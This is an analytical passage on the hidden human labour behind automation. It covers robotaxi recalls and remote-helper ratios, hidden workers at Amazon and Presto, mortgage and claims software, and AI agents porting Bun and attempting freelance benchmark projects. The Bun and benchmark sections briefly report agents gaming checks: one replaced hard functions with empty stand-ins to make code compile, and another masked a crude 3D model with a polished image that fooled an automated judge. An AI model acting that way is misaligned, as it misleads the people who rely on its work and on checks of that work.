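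Rio Tinto's ore trains in Western Australia partly support the explanation that divided ownership keeps drivers on trains. They run without drivers on the company's own network of about 1,700 kilometres, after a project that cost about $940 million. The network crosses open country and has level crossings, so neither rules out driverless trains. But it also has a single owner, mostly one kind of cargo and few neighbours. Most of Japan's large passenger railways own both their tracks and their trains and still employ drivers, so divided ownership can't be the whole explanation.

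Labour agreements account for some of the delay. The Paris Métro had a plan for full automation as early as 1986, but according to the French magazine Capital, its managers had an unwritten agreement with the unions to automate no more than one line at a time. In the United States, a 1964 law requires transit agencies that accept federal grants to protect their employees from being worse off as a result. A 1976 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that an agency could eliminate jobs under this law only as the people in them retired or left. Metro managers also face little pressure to cut costs, because no competitor can run cheaper trains through the same tunnels.

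Railways also have less to gain from removing drivers. If a driver costs $60 an hour and the train carries 300 passengers, each passenger pays 20 cents an hour for the driver, while a lone passenger in a taxi would pay the full $60. At New York City Transit, labour accounts for about 60 percent of expenses, and about a fifth of employees work in subway operations. If those employees earn average pay, doing without all of them would cut expenses by about 12 percent, and doing without only the drivers would save less. Because the saving per passenger is so small, even modest obstacles may be enough to keep drivers on trains.

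### Roads that change overnight

In 2014 Autor compared the Google car, the forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis, to "a train running on invisible tracks". Engineers prepared detailed maps by hand, and the car checked them against what its sensors detected. If the road differed significantly from the map, because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic, the car alerted the person at the wheel to take over. The map was a kind of environmental control, but other people controlled the road itself and could change it without telling Google.

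Waymo's cars no longer have anyone at the wheel, and in 2025 the company expanded its motorway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars. The company gave its reasons in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

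The first failures occurred in Phoenix, where one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to motorways on June 25.

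According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the roadworks in some cases and gave too much weight to avoiding other motorway hazards in others. Only the first is clearly a case of the world changing faster than the software's model of it. Even then, the road authority had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, so the information existed but Waymo's cars did not use it. A mine operator has less of this trouble because it plans its own roadworks.

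Sullivan argues in *As AI enteres the real world* that the problem was not exotic, since construction is hardly rare on motorways, and he calls the recall "a ridiculous engineering failure". He is right that roadworks are common, and a fleet could meet them many times a night even if each passenger rarely did. Suppose there is one closure for every 500 miles of motorway on a given night. A 15-mile trip then has about a 3 percent chance of meeting one, and if each of the 3,871 cars made one such trip, they would meet about 116 closures in total.

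Roadworks may be common, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs, lights and workers. Waymo's cars presumably handled many sites correctly, but the filing doesn't include that number, so there is no way to work out the failure rate. The 13 failures could come from a poor system or from a good one that drives a great deal. Twelve of them fell on two days, which suggests that particular layouts caused one car after another to fail. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same.

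Waymo's remedy included new software that recognises roadworks better and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote helpers more ability to assist a car that enters one. Because Waymo does not control the road, it has to keep collecting information about it and be ready for what it misses.

### What makes an environment hard to control

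Waymo's other recalls show how many parties control the environment on public roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded away its stop sign. A warehouse owner could change a signal that robots misread, but Waymo would have to persuade a great many public bodies to redesign their school buses. When the benefits of a change are spread across many owners, each may also wait for somebody else to pay for it.

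An environment open to the public is harder to make predictable, because people respond to the machines. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always stops for them may step out more often. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could disable robotaxis by placing traffic cones on the bonnets. The problem is more persistent for spam filters, because senders rewrite their messages to get past each new rule. In such cases, the past frequency of an exception is a poor guide to its future frequency, because people may produce it on purpose once they learn that it works.

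Change is less of a problem if the company operating the machine makes the changes itself. A mine's roads may move more often than a city's, but the mine's own planners move them. How often the environment changes therefore seems less important than whether the machine's operator learns of a change in time. A city could make its roads more predictable, without making them more uniform, by publishing every lane closure accurately before work began, as long as crews put out the cones where the plan said.

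Customers can also object to the regularity itself. Langlois contrasts two attempts to replace service workers with machines. Cash machines reduced the number of bank tellers, but the automat, a restaurant that served food from coin-operated compartments, failed to displace waiters. Most people withdrawing money want the same thing, while many diners want things the compartments don't offer, including a waiter's attention. Even if a company can cheaply add choices to a menu, it can't standardise a service that people buy because it responds to them.

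### What a narrow domain leaves out

When engineers can't make the surroundings predictable, a company can limit its service to conditions that already are. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that Waymo found in its cars, which might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA acknowledging the recall. Every affected car had been updated by April 20, 2026. The restriction was sensible and quick, but it also took cars off the road in weather when people are especially likely to want a taxi.

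The share of trips that a narrow domain covers is therefore a poor measure of how much value it keeps. Motorway trips may be a minority of rides, but they tend to be long, and not driving saves the most time on long journeys. CBS News reported that one couple whose Waymo sped through roadworks in May had been travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco. Without motorways, that trip would take much longer, and some passengers would drive themselves.

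The loss from a narrow domain is larger for a household that hopes to give up its car than for customers buying single trips. Suppose the household makes 20 trips a week and a robotaxi can handle each one with an independent probability of 95 percent. The chance that it can handle all 20 is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36 percent. In most weeks the household would need another way to make at least one trip, so it may decide to keep the car and continue paying for insurance and parking. The robotaxi company can still do well, because it sells trips one at a time and earns money on 19 out of 20.

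The mortgage lender could also take only the simplest applications. But people with simple applications can borrow almost anywhere, so lenders compete hard for them and earn little on each loan. A borrower with a side job and an ex-spouse on the title has fewer offers and may pay more for a loan. If the lender turned such people away, it would avoid most of its exceptions but might lose its most profitable customers.

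## Records of vehicles supervised from a distance

Waymo and its competitors cannot make public roads predictable enough for their cars never to need help, so they employ people who advise the cars from an office. Wentworth thought reaction times would rule out this kind of one-to-many supervision for cars. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who in February 2026 asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles what their remote workers do and how often.

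### How a car asks for help

In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while its software does all the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) bases the distinction on how the person and the vehicle interact, not on the design of the person's workplace.

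Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses only remote assistance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might need advice. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

Waymo gave a fuller description in its reply to Markey. When a car encounters an ambiguous scene, it sends a question, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software assigns the question to an available helper with the right certification. While waiting, the car may slow down or stop, but it remains in control and keeps working on the problem. The helper usually answers within seconds. The car then checks the advice against current sensor data and follows, delays or rejects it. The helper returns to a pool and takes the next question, which may come from any car in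 the fleet.

In one example, a car waited before taking a route suggested by a helper because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make room, and the helper proposed that it rejoin the road. Helpers also answer much simpler questions, such as whether a passenger is still in the car or has left it dirty. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

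According to Waymo, its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a helper answers. Helpers can usually answer the rest quickly because most of what they need to know is visible in the street, whereas a clerk who opens a half-finished mortgage file has far more to learn.

The car's ability to reject advice gives only limited protection against human error. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a helper gave the car incorrect information. Software that needs help to interpret a scene may be unable to tell when the helper has misinterpreted it. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed, but has no evidence that either did.

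### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla allows its helpers to drive a car as a last resort. They can first change its destination, restart its systems or nudge it a short distance. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10, according to Tesla's reply to Markey. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

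The speed limit reduces the danger from delays in the connection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 8.7 metres at 65. Remote driving requires one person for each moving car, so a company can't use it routinely and still have each helper cover dozens of cars.

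Waymo has a more restricted tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

A car may have supervisors on the road as well as remote staff. Futurism cites a January 2026 Electrek report that Tesla appeared to have people following its robotaxis in other cars for the whole trip. A robotaxi with its own follow car saves no driving labour, however few people work in the control room.

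### Vehicles per helper

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most useful staffing figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish trade magazine, reports figures for two Chinese companies from a newsletter that follows their investor calls. WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had three vehicles per operator.

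The supervision ratios are hard to compare. Waymo's fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, so if a third of the fleet were off the road, each helper would cover about 29 active cars. WeRide may count its operators differently. According to Human Progress, a website that reposted a commentary on Waymo's figures, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. If so, part of WeRide's improvement may reflect looser regulation rather than better technology.

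If the cars needed no other staff, WeRide would have saved 90 percent of driving labour with 10 vehicles per operator and 97.5 percent after moving to 40. Its lower ratio in Saudi Arabia would still save 67 percent.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* puts it at about 4,000 cars in 15 cities, giving about 500,000 rides a week. With February's 70 helpers, that would be about 57 cars per helper, but Waymo may well have hired more helpers since.

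### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would not be very informative, because its cars resolve most of them without help. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said the numbers could be misleading because companies count requests differently. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, the engineer whose drone experiments with Mitchell measured the effects of waiting, suspects the companies are withholding the numbers because they would show how far the cars are from true autonomy.

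Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per helper can't settle the argument about autonomy, because it is compatible with very different rates of requests for help. The cars drive about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that a helper is on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds, helpers who were busy half the time would answer a question for every six miles of driving, while helpers who were busy only 3 percent of the time would answer one about every 95 miles.

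The staffing level puts an upper limit on the cost of remote help. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars travel about ten miles per ride, including the distance without a passenger, which would take a driver 40 minutes at 15 miles an hour. At that speed, the helpers' paid time is less than 5 percent of the time drivers would need.

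Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, told CNBC in 2023 that its cars were in a session with a remote assistant for 2 to 4 percent of their time on the road, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. On those figures, an assistant was busy 30 to 80 percent of the time. At the upper end, assistants would have little spare capacity if many cars needed help at once.

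The New York Times reported the same autumn that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car. That figure counts everyone who supported the cars, including those off shift, so it is consistent with the ratio of 15 to 20 cars per assistant. If they worked 40-hour weeks, about one person would be on duty for every three cars. Cruise was still small and expanding, so it probably had more staff per car than a mature service would need.

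Cruise also showed how a safe waiting state can fail. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision, so a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk injured her further. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

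### The rest of a driver's work

Taxi drivers also watch passengers, clean up after them and shut doors they leave open. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) reports that Leah Kaplan, a systems engineer at George Washington University, told the Nashville Scene that people marvel at a driverless car and forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing".

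Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, used observations, interviews and government data on occupations to study where that work goes. They found that a company may spread a driver's tasks among several jobs ("distributing"), combine tasks into a new or larger job ("consolidating"), or create jobs that support the automated system ("scaffolding"). At a robotaxi company, for example, a cleaner may take over one part of the driver's job and a remote helper another, while a technician looks after sensors that an ordinary taxi doesn't have.

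Much of this work happens at depots. Each visit involves cleaning and safety checks as well as charging, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026). Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, based on an interview with one depot worker, reports that each Waymo depot has about 70 workers. The man interviewed earned $29 an hour parking and charging cars, collecting their data and passing dirty cars to a cleaner. He worked for a contractor, so a count of Waymo's own employees would not include him.

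The depots may employ many more people than the remote centres. Keeping 70 helpers on duty day and night takes about 300 employees on 40-hour weeks. If Waymo had one depot with 70 workers in each of the 14 cities that Jalopnik counted, it would have nearly 1,000 depot workers. This is a rough estimate, since some cities have several depots and others may have smaller ones.

Passengers also create exceptions unrelated to driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo trip. A remote helper, who couldn't shake him awake as a taxi driver could, tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and then called the emergency services. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

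Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about unresponsive passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote helper can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 percent of the calls lead to a hospital visit. Better driving software would not help, because the car can already wait safely while a passenger sleeps. The helper calls because they can't safely assume that the passenger is only asleep.

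Some smaller problems also need a person at the car. The Los Angeles Times also reports that robotaxi companies pay nearby gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. At least two women have given birth in Waymo cars.

Public employees do some of this work, so it doesn't appear in a company's labour costs. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, says local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated driving. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, says cities generally pay for robotaxi work from existing funds and take staff away from other projects.

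Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, compares Kaplan's recent work with an earlier cost model that drew on interviews with 27 experts. The model estimated that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent, well short of the 98 percent one might infer from 43 cars per helper. The estimate dates from 2024 and depends on assumed staffing levels, so it doesn't measure how many jobs have actually been lost.

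### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. The outage affected a large part of the local fleet at once, unlike in the queueing example, where cars run into trouble independently.

Waymo published its own account three days later. It said its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a helper to confirm that this was right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

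Waymo's account includes little about how much work it took to clear the streets. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 60 cars had to be moved and that some had blocked emergency workers.

A shortage of helpers may not explain the backlog. If Waymo had about as many helpers in December as in February, 70 people taking 30 seconds per question could have answered 8,400 questions an hour, more than the number of dark signals the fleet crossed all day. The questions may have come in a short burst or taken much longer than usual to answer. Perhaps only some helpers were certified to answer them, or the outage slowed the mobile network.

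Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. After the power cut, it said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, when extra helpers would be hard to find at short notice. But it also removes a human check, so the software has to be right more often by itself.

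Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and can call in more of them, transfer work between centres or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Offering fewer rides would stop a surge from growing, but the company would still have to deal with the cars already on the road.

### Delivery robots and drones

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found workers walking behind some delivery robots for their whole routes, although such robots seem easier to supervise from a distance because they move slowly and can usually stop without much danger. The workers hid in nearby buildings during deliveries and came out only if customers had trouble collecting their orders. The paper calls this "staged autonomy". A robot with a hidden attendant looks to customers much like one that needs none, but it saves far less labour.

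Small drones have the advantage of flying above most obstacles. A multirotor can hover, and many drones can return to base or land without instructions, but the battery limits how long they can wait. Bad weather could force every drone in an area to land at once, much as the power cut stopped many robotaxis.

Part 107, the standard US rule for small commercial drones, allows a person to fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Delivery companies work under separate approvals. Press reports have put the limit for Wing, Alphabet's drone company, at 32 aircraft per pilot, though a pilot may have far fewer in the air on an ordinary day.

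In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. It would reduce the need for individual waivers and let a "flight coordinator" oversee largely automated flights. As with robotaxis, this would take the pilot off the controls but still require people to load parcels, maintain the aircraft and recover any that land in the wrong place.

### Airliners with fewer pilots

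Airliners fly most of each journey on autopilot, but they still carry at least two pilots. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. An airline could then use two pilots on some long flights that now need three or more. Both pilots would still be on board, and nobody on the ground would supervise several airliners at once.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of the idea from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In 2025 the researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, they could not show the arrangement to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and would have nobody there to catch mistakes. The resting pilot would need time to wake up and understand the situation before helping. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty when they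 took over a process they had not been following.

An airliner can't stop and wait for the second pilot to catch up. Doing without one pilot also saves little per passenger, just $1 an hour if a pilot costs $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 300 people. As on the railways, such a small saving gives companies and regulators little reason to accept a new risk.

### Wentworth's car, six years later

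Wentworth guessed that a car would lose most of its value if it needed a driver's help on one trip in 100. Waymo's cars may well request remote help more often than that, yet they no longer have drivers. His guess could still be right, because his driver was there to prevent accidents. Waymo's cars avoid collisions by themselves, and remote helpers advise them on problems that can wait at least a few seconds.

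A car with the failure rate Wentworth imagined would be unusable with this kind of supervision. At 400,000 rides a week, one dangerous failure per 100 rides would mean 4,000 a week. Helpers who take several seconds to respond could prevent few of the resulting crashes, and cars that didn't detect the danger wouldn't alert them. Waymo's cars still fail to detect some problems, as when they drove into closed motorway lanes. The company had to make dangerous failures rare before it could remove the driver, which supports Wentworth's claim that much of the value of automation depends on handling rare cases.

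But he was too pessimistic about one person overseeing many cars, at least where the cars can stop safely. Waymo's passengers could read or sleep before the company had automated every decision. The power cut shows that stopping is less safe when many cars stop in the same streets, so a company can't rely on stopping for every exception.

These benefits also reach few people so far. Waymo provides about 500,000 rides a week, while Uber handles about 300 million trips a week worldwide, including deliveries, according to The Daily Upside. A driverless service can also save its passengers time and still lose money. Elektroniktidningen reports that no robotaxi business was profitable in 2026, and that WeRide lost $231 million in 2025.

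Even a much better supervision ratio might do little to change that. If a helper costs $30 an hour and supervises 40 cars, remote help costs 75 cents per car per hour. Doubling the ratio to 80 would save about 38 cents per car per hour, or $6 over a 16-hour day, while one more hour a day with paying passengers might bring in $25. Similarly, in the cost model that Salvador describes, annual mileage and the share of time a car is in use affect competitiveness the most.

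## Records from office work and software

Most loans at Wentworth's mortgage start-up still needed a person, even though office work should be easier to supervise than driving because a file can usually wait until somebody has time for it. American lenders have used software to assess mortgages for about 30 years, so his experience can be compared with a long record.

### Mortgages

In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, introduced automated underwriting. A lender enters the borrower's income, debts, savings and credit report, along with details of the property. The software estimates the risk of default and, usually within minutes, recommends approval or refers the application to a human underwriter.

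The software approves a mortgage on condition that somebody confirms that the borrower earns the stated income, that the house is worth the price and that nobody else has a claim to it. It assesses the loan as the application describes it, and people still do much of the work of checking that description. Since 2016 Fannie Mae has let lenders confirm some incomes and bank balances electronically, and it waives the appraisal on some loans. These changes adapt the inputs to the software, and they help most with a salaried employee whose pay is already in a payroll company's database.

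*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) compared lenders that offered a fully online application with other American lenders between 2010 and 2016. The technology-based lenders processed loans about ten days, or 20 percent, faster after adjusting for differences in borrowers, loans and places. Their loans did not default more often, so careless approval doesn't explain the speed. When applications doubled, loans took about 7.5 days longer to process at the technology-based lenders and about 13.5 days longer at the others.

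Even with ten days saved, a file still took about 40 days, far from the instant answer Wentworth's company wanted to give. But calendar days are a poor measure of labour, because a file spends much of its time waiting for an appraiser, a seller or the borrower.

Mortgages remain slow and expensive. In recent years they have taken around six weeks to close on average, according to industry figures. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, put the average cost of producing a loan at about $11,000 in mid-2025, compared with an average of under $8,000 since 2008. That cost includes sales commissions, and lenders spread their fixed costs over fewer loans when high interest rates reduce demand, so the increase doesn't show that the software failed. The share of mortgages decided without a person is harder to establish, because federal disclosure data record the underwriting software a lender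 used and its recommendation, but not whether anyone then reviewed the file.

Unsecured personal loans, by comparison, involve no house, and so no appraisal, roof repair or ex-spouse on the title. Upstart, an American company that arranges such loans online, reported that about 90 percent of its loans in 2024 needed no human involvement on its side from the first enquiry to the payment. The figure counts only completed loans, so it leaves out applicants who gave up or whom Upstart rejected. Even so, lending seems easy to automate when each case has few conditions.

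### Insurance claims

American health insurers also settle most claims automatically. In a survey by their trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans, software processed about 79 percent of claims in 2011 without human involvement, and 94 percent arrived electronically.

Most of these claims reach the insurer in a standard electronic format set by federal rules. The doctor's office describes the visit with a diagnosis code and a code for each treatment, so the software can check whether the policy covers that treatment for that diagnosis. This moves some of the labour to hospitals and clinics, which employ people to turn medical notes into codes. The insurer's saving therefore overstates the saving to the health system.

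Cases with more conditions are also more likely to have an exception. If software has a 95 percent chance of handling each condition, independently of the others, a claim with three conditions has an 86 percent chance of having no exceptions, while a mortgage with 30 has a 21 percent chance. Exceptions among claims probably also cluster, with a long hospital stay producing many and a routine check-up none. A reviewer who opens a simple claim has much less to read than the mortgage clerk.

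An insurance claim settled without a person may still be settled wrongly. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. If patients have to appeal to expose a wrong rejection, they do part of the insurer's checking, and many never appeal.

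### Two services with hidden helpers

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers take goods and leave without queuing. Cameras and shelf sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In April 2024 The Information reported that the system relied on about 1,000 workers in India. According to its source, people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50 per 1,000.

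Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mostly labelled video to improve the system, and confirmed purchases only in the small minority of visits where the software was unsure. The two accounts may count different things, since labelling a past visit for training also involves reviewing a sale. Only the reviews needed to produce a bill show how much labour the system saved.

Basket size may explain how the rate could have been so high. If each basket held ten items and the software identified each one independently with a success rate of 89 percent, about 70 percent of baskets would need human review. Meeting the target of 5 percent would require a success rate of 99.5 percent per item. With three items per basket, a success rate of 89 percent would reduce reviews to about 30 percent. In 2024 Amazon removed the system from its large American supermarkets but kept it in smaller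 shops, which fits this arithmetic, although cost and customers' preferences also played a part.

A receipt can arrive an hour late without much harm, so a few reviewers could serve many shops, but drive-through customers expect a reply within seconds. Presto Automation sold restaurant chains a voice system to take their orders, and disclosed in filings in late 2023 that off-site workers, some of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70 percent of orders. A restaurant could still save labour because its own staff no longer took the order, but much of the work had moved abroad rather than been automated.

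A remote worker can listen to only one conversation at a time. If an order takes a minute and a busy lane receives 30 an hour, a worker who listens to every order can cover at most two lanes, or one if customers must never wait. Orders are short, so the worker needs little context, but has to listen live to catch a mistake before the kitchen starts cooking.

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders handled by Presto's own version needed human help. The commission also found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech technology in its earlier units. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the commission imposed no fine, citing the company's finances and cooperation.

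### The Bun port

Software has produced a much more favourable case. Bun is a program that runs code written in the web languages JavaScript and TypeScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors before a program runs. AI agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, and Sumner, Bun's creator, was the only engineer supervising them. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

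Sumner first spent about three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one agent did a piece of work, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

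The existing tests did much of the checking that he would otherwise have had to do. They were written in TypeScript and used Bun as a customer's program would, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. An agent could see from a failed test roughly where the problem was, so the failures served as a list of work to do. Within two days of the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

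The finished change added about a million lines, so Sumner could not have read everything. He would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, for 11 days. Instead, he read samples and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching mistakes. When he saw a recurring fault, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code, so one correction could improve hundreds of files. For example, agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and he stopped this by tightening the reviewers' instructions.

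The port was also not urgent. Nobody depended on the new version while the agents were writing it, so a mistake would only delay the work. Supervising the port took a lot of context, but Sumner already had most of it because he had written the first version of Bun.

Even this test suite missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the port introduced and the team later fixed. In one, Rust omitted a line of code that Zig would have kept in the released program, so a feature worked in developers' builds but failed for users. In another, a placeholder number cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

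Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and gave him early access to the model, so he has an interest in the result. But people are using the program, because Anthropic put the Rust version into Claude Code, its coding tool, in June. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his own copy and found convincing evidence of it there. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also claims that the newer models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such projects are unusually easy to check because the old program already defines the right behaviour, whereas a new product has no earlier version to compare it with.

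### How often agents need steering

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure covers six months of work by OpenAI's research staff. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones.

The figure is a poor measure of how much labour the agents saved. If the need for help arose at random, once per eight hours of work on average, 53 percent of six-hour tasks would need it at least once. If each intervention took ten minutes, the agents would still save nearly all the labour. But the figure would be the same if each of those tasks needed a dozen corrections from someone who had to reread the work every time. It also leaves out the time people spent on failed tasks.

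By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for a total of 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. This ratio isn't comparable to Waymo's 43 cars per helper, because researchers also do their own work, and an agent running for eight hours may produce more or less than a person would in the same time.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can finish paid work without such steering. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video and data analysis, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. Human judges compare each result with the work the client originally paid for. An agent succeeds on a project only if its result is at least as good, so the score counts whole projects.

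The best score rose from 2.5 percent when the test appeared in October 2025 to 15.8 percent the following July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent, as given in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

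A client who uses an agent for such work still has to find out which projects it has done badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Someone had to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for this kind of inspection and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of work by earlier AI models. On work by two newer models, the judge accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. Better agents seem to make more convincing mistakes, so a checker that worked on older agents may miss the mistakes of newer ones.

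The projects can wait while someone checks the work, but each attempt costs money even if it fails. The median project in the test paid $200. If an agent succeeds 41.3 percent of the time and the client hires a freelancer after every failure, each attempt saves about $83 in freelancer fees on average. The attempt and the check must together cost less than that for the client to save money. In July the test allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for other models. At $150, the client would lose money on a typical project even before paying for the check. A failed attempt may still be useful to the freelancer who takes over, though it would take time to understand.

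Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents do best at audio, images, reports and looking up data. They do worst where many files must be consistent, as in a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. One inconsistency there can spoil the whole delivery, as in Kremer's O-ring model. The test also leaves out conversations with the client and projects that run for months. For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the test would not imply that AI could do a whole profession.

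### What a demand for reliability costs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it reliably. It gives agents software tasks with known human completion times and fits a curve to the results. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it gives an 80 percent chance. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. The gap was roughly fivefold across models, but METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, later in 2025, were further apart, at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes.

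The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. A fivefold gap between the horizons implies that b is about 0.86. The horizon for 99 percent reliability is then about 200 times shorter than the one for 50 percent. An agent with an even chance at a five-hour task would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about a minute and a half.

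Estimates of how long horizons take to double range from about four to seven months. At those rates, an agent's 80 percent horizon would reach today's 50 percent horizon in 9 to 16 months, and its 99 percent horizon would get there in two and a half to four and a half years. Each additional nine of reliability takes about four doublings, which resembles Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work. But this only weakly supports his claim, because the result follows from the shape of the curve.

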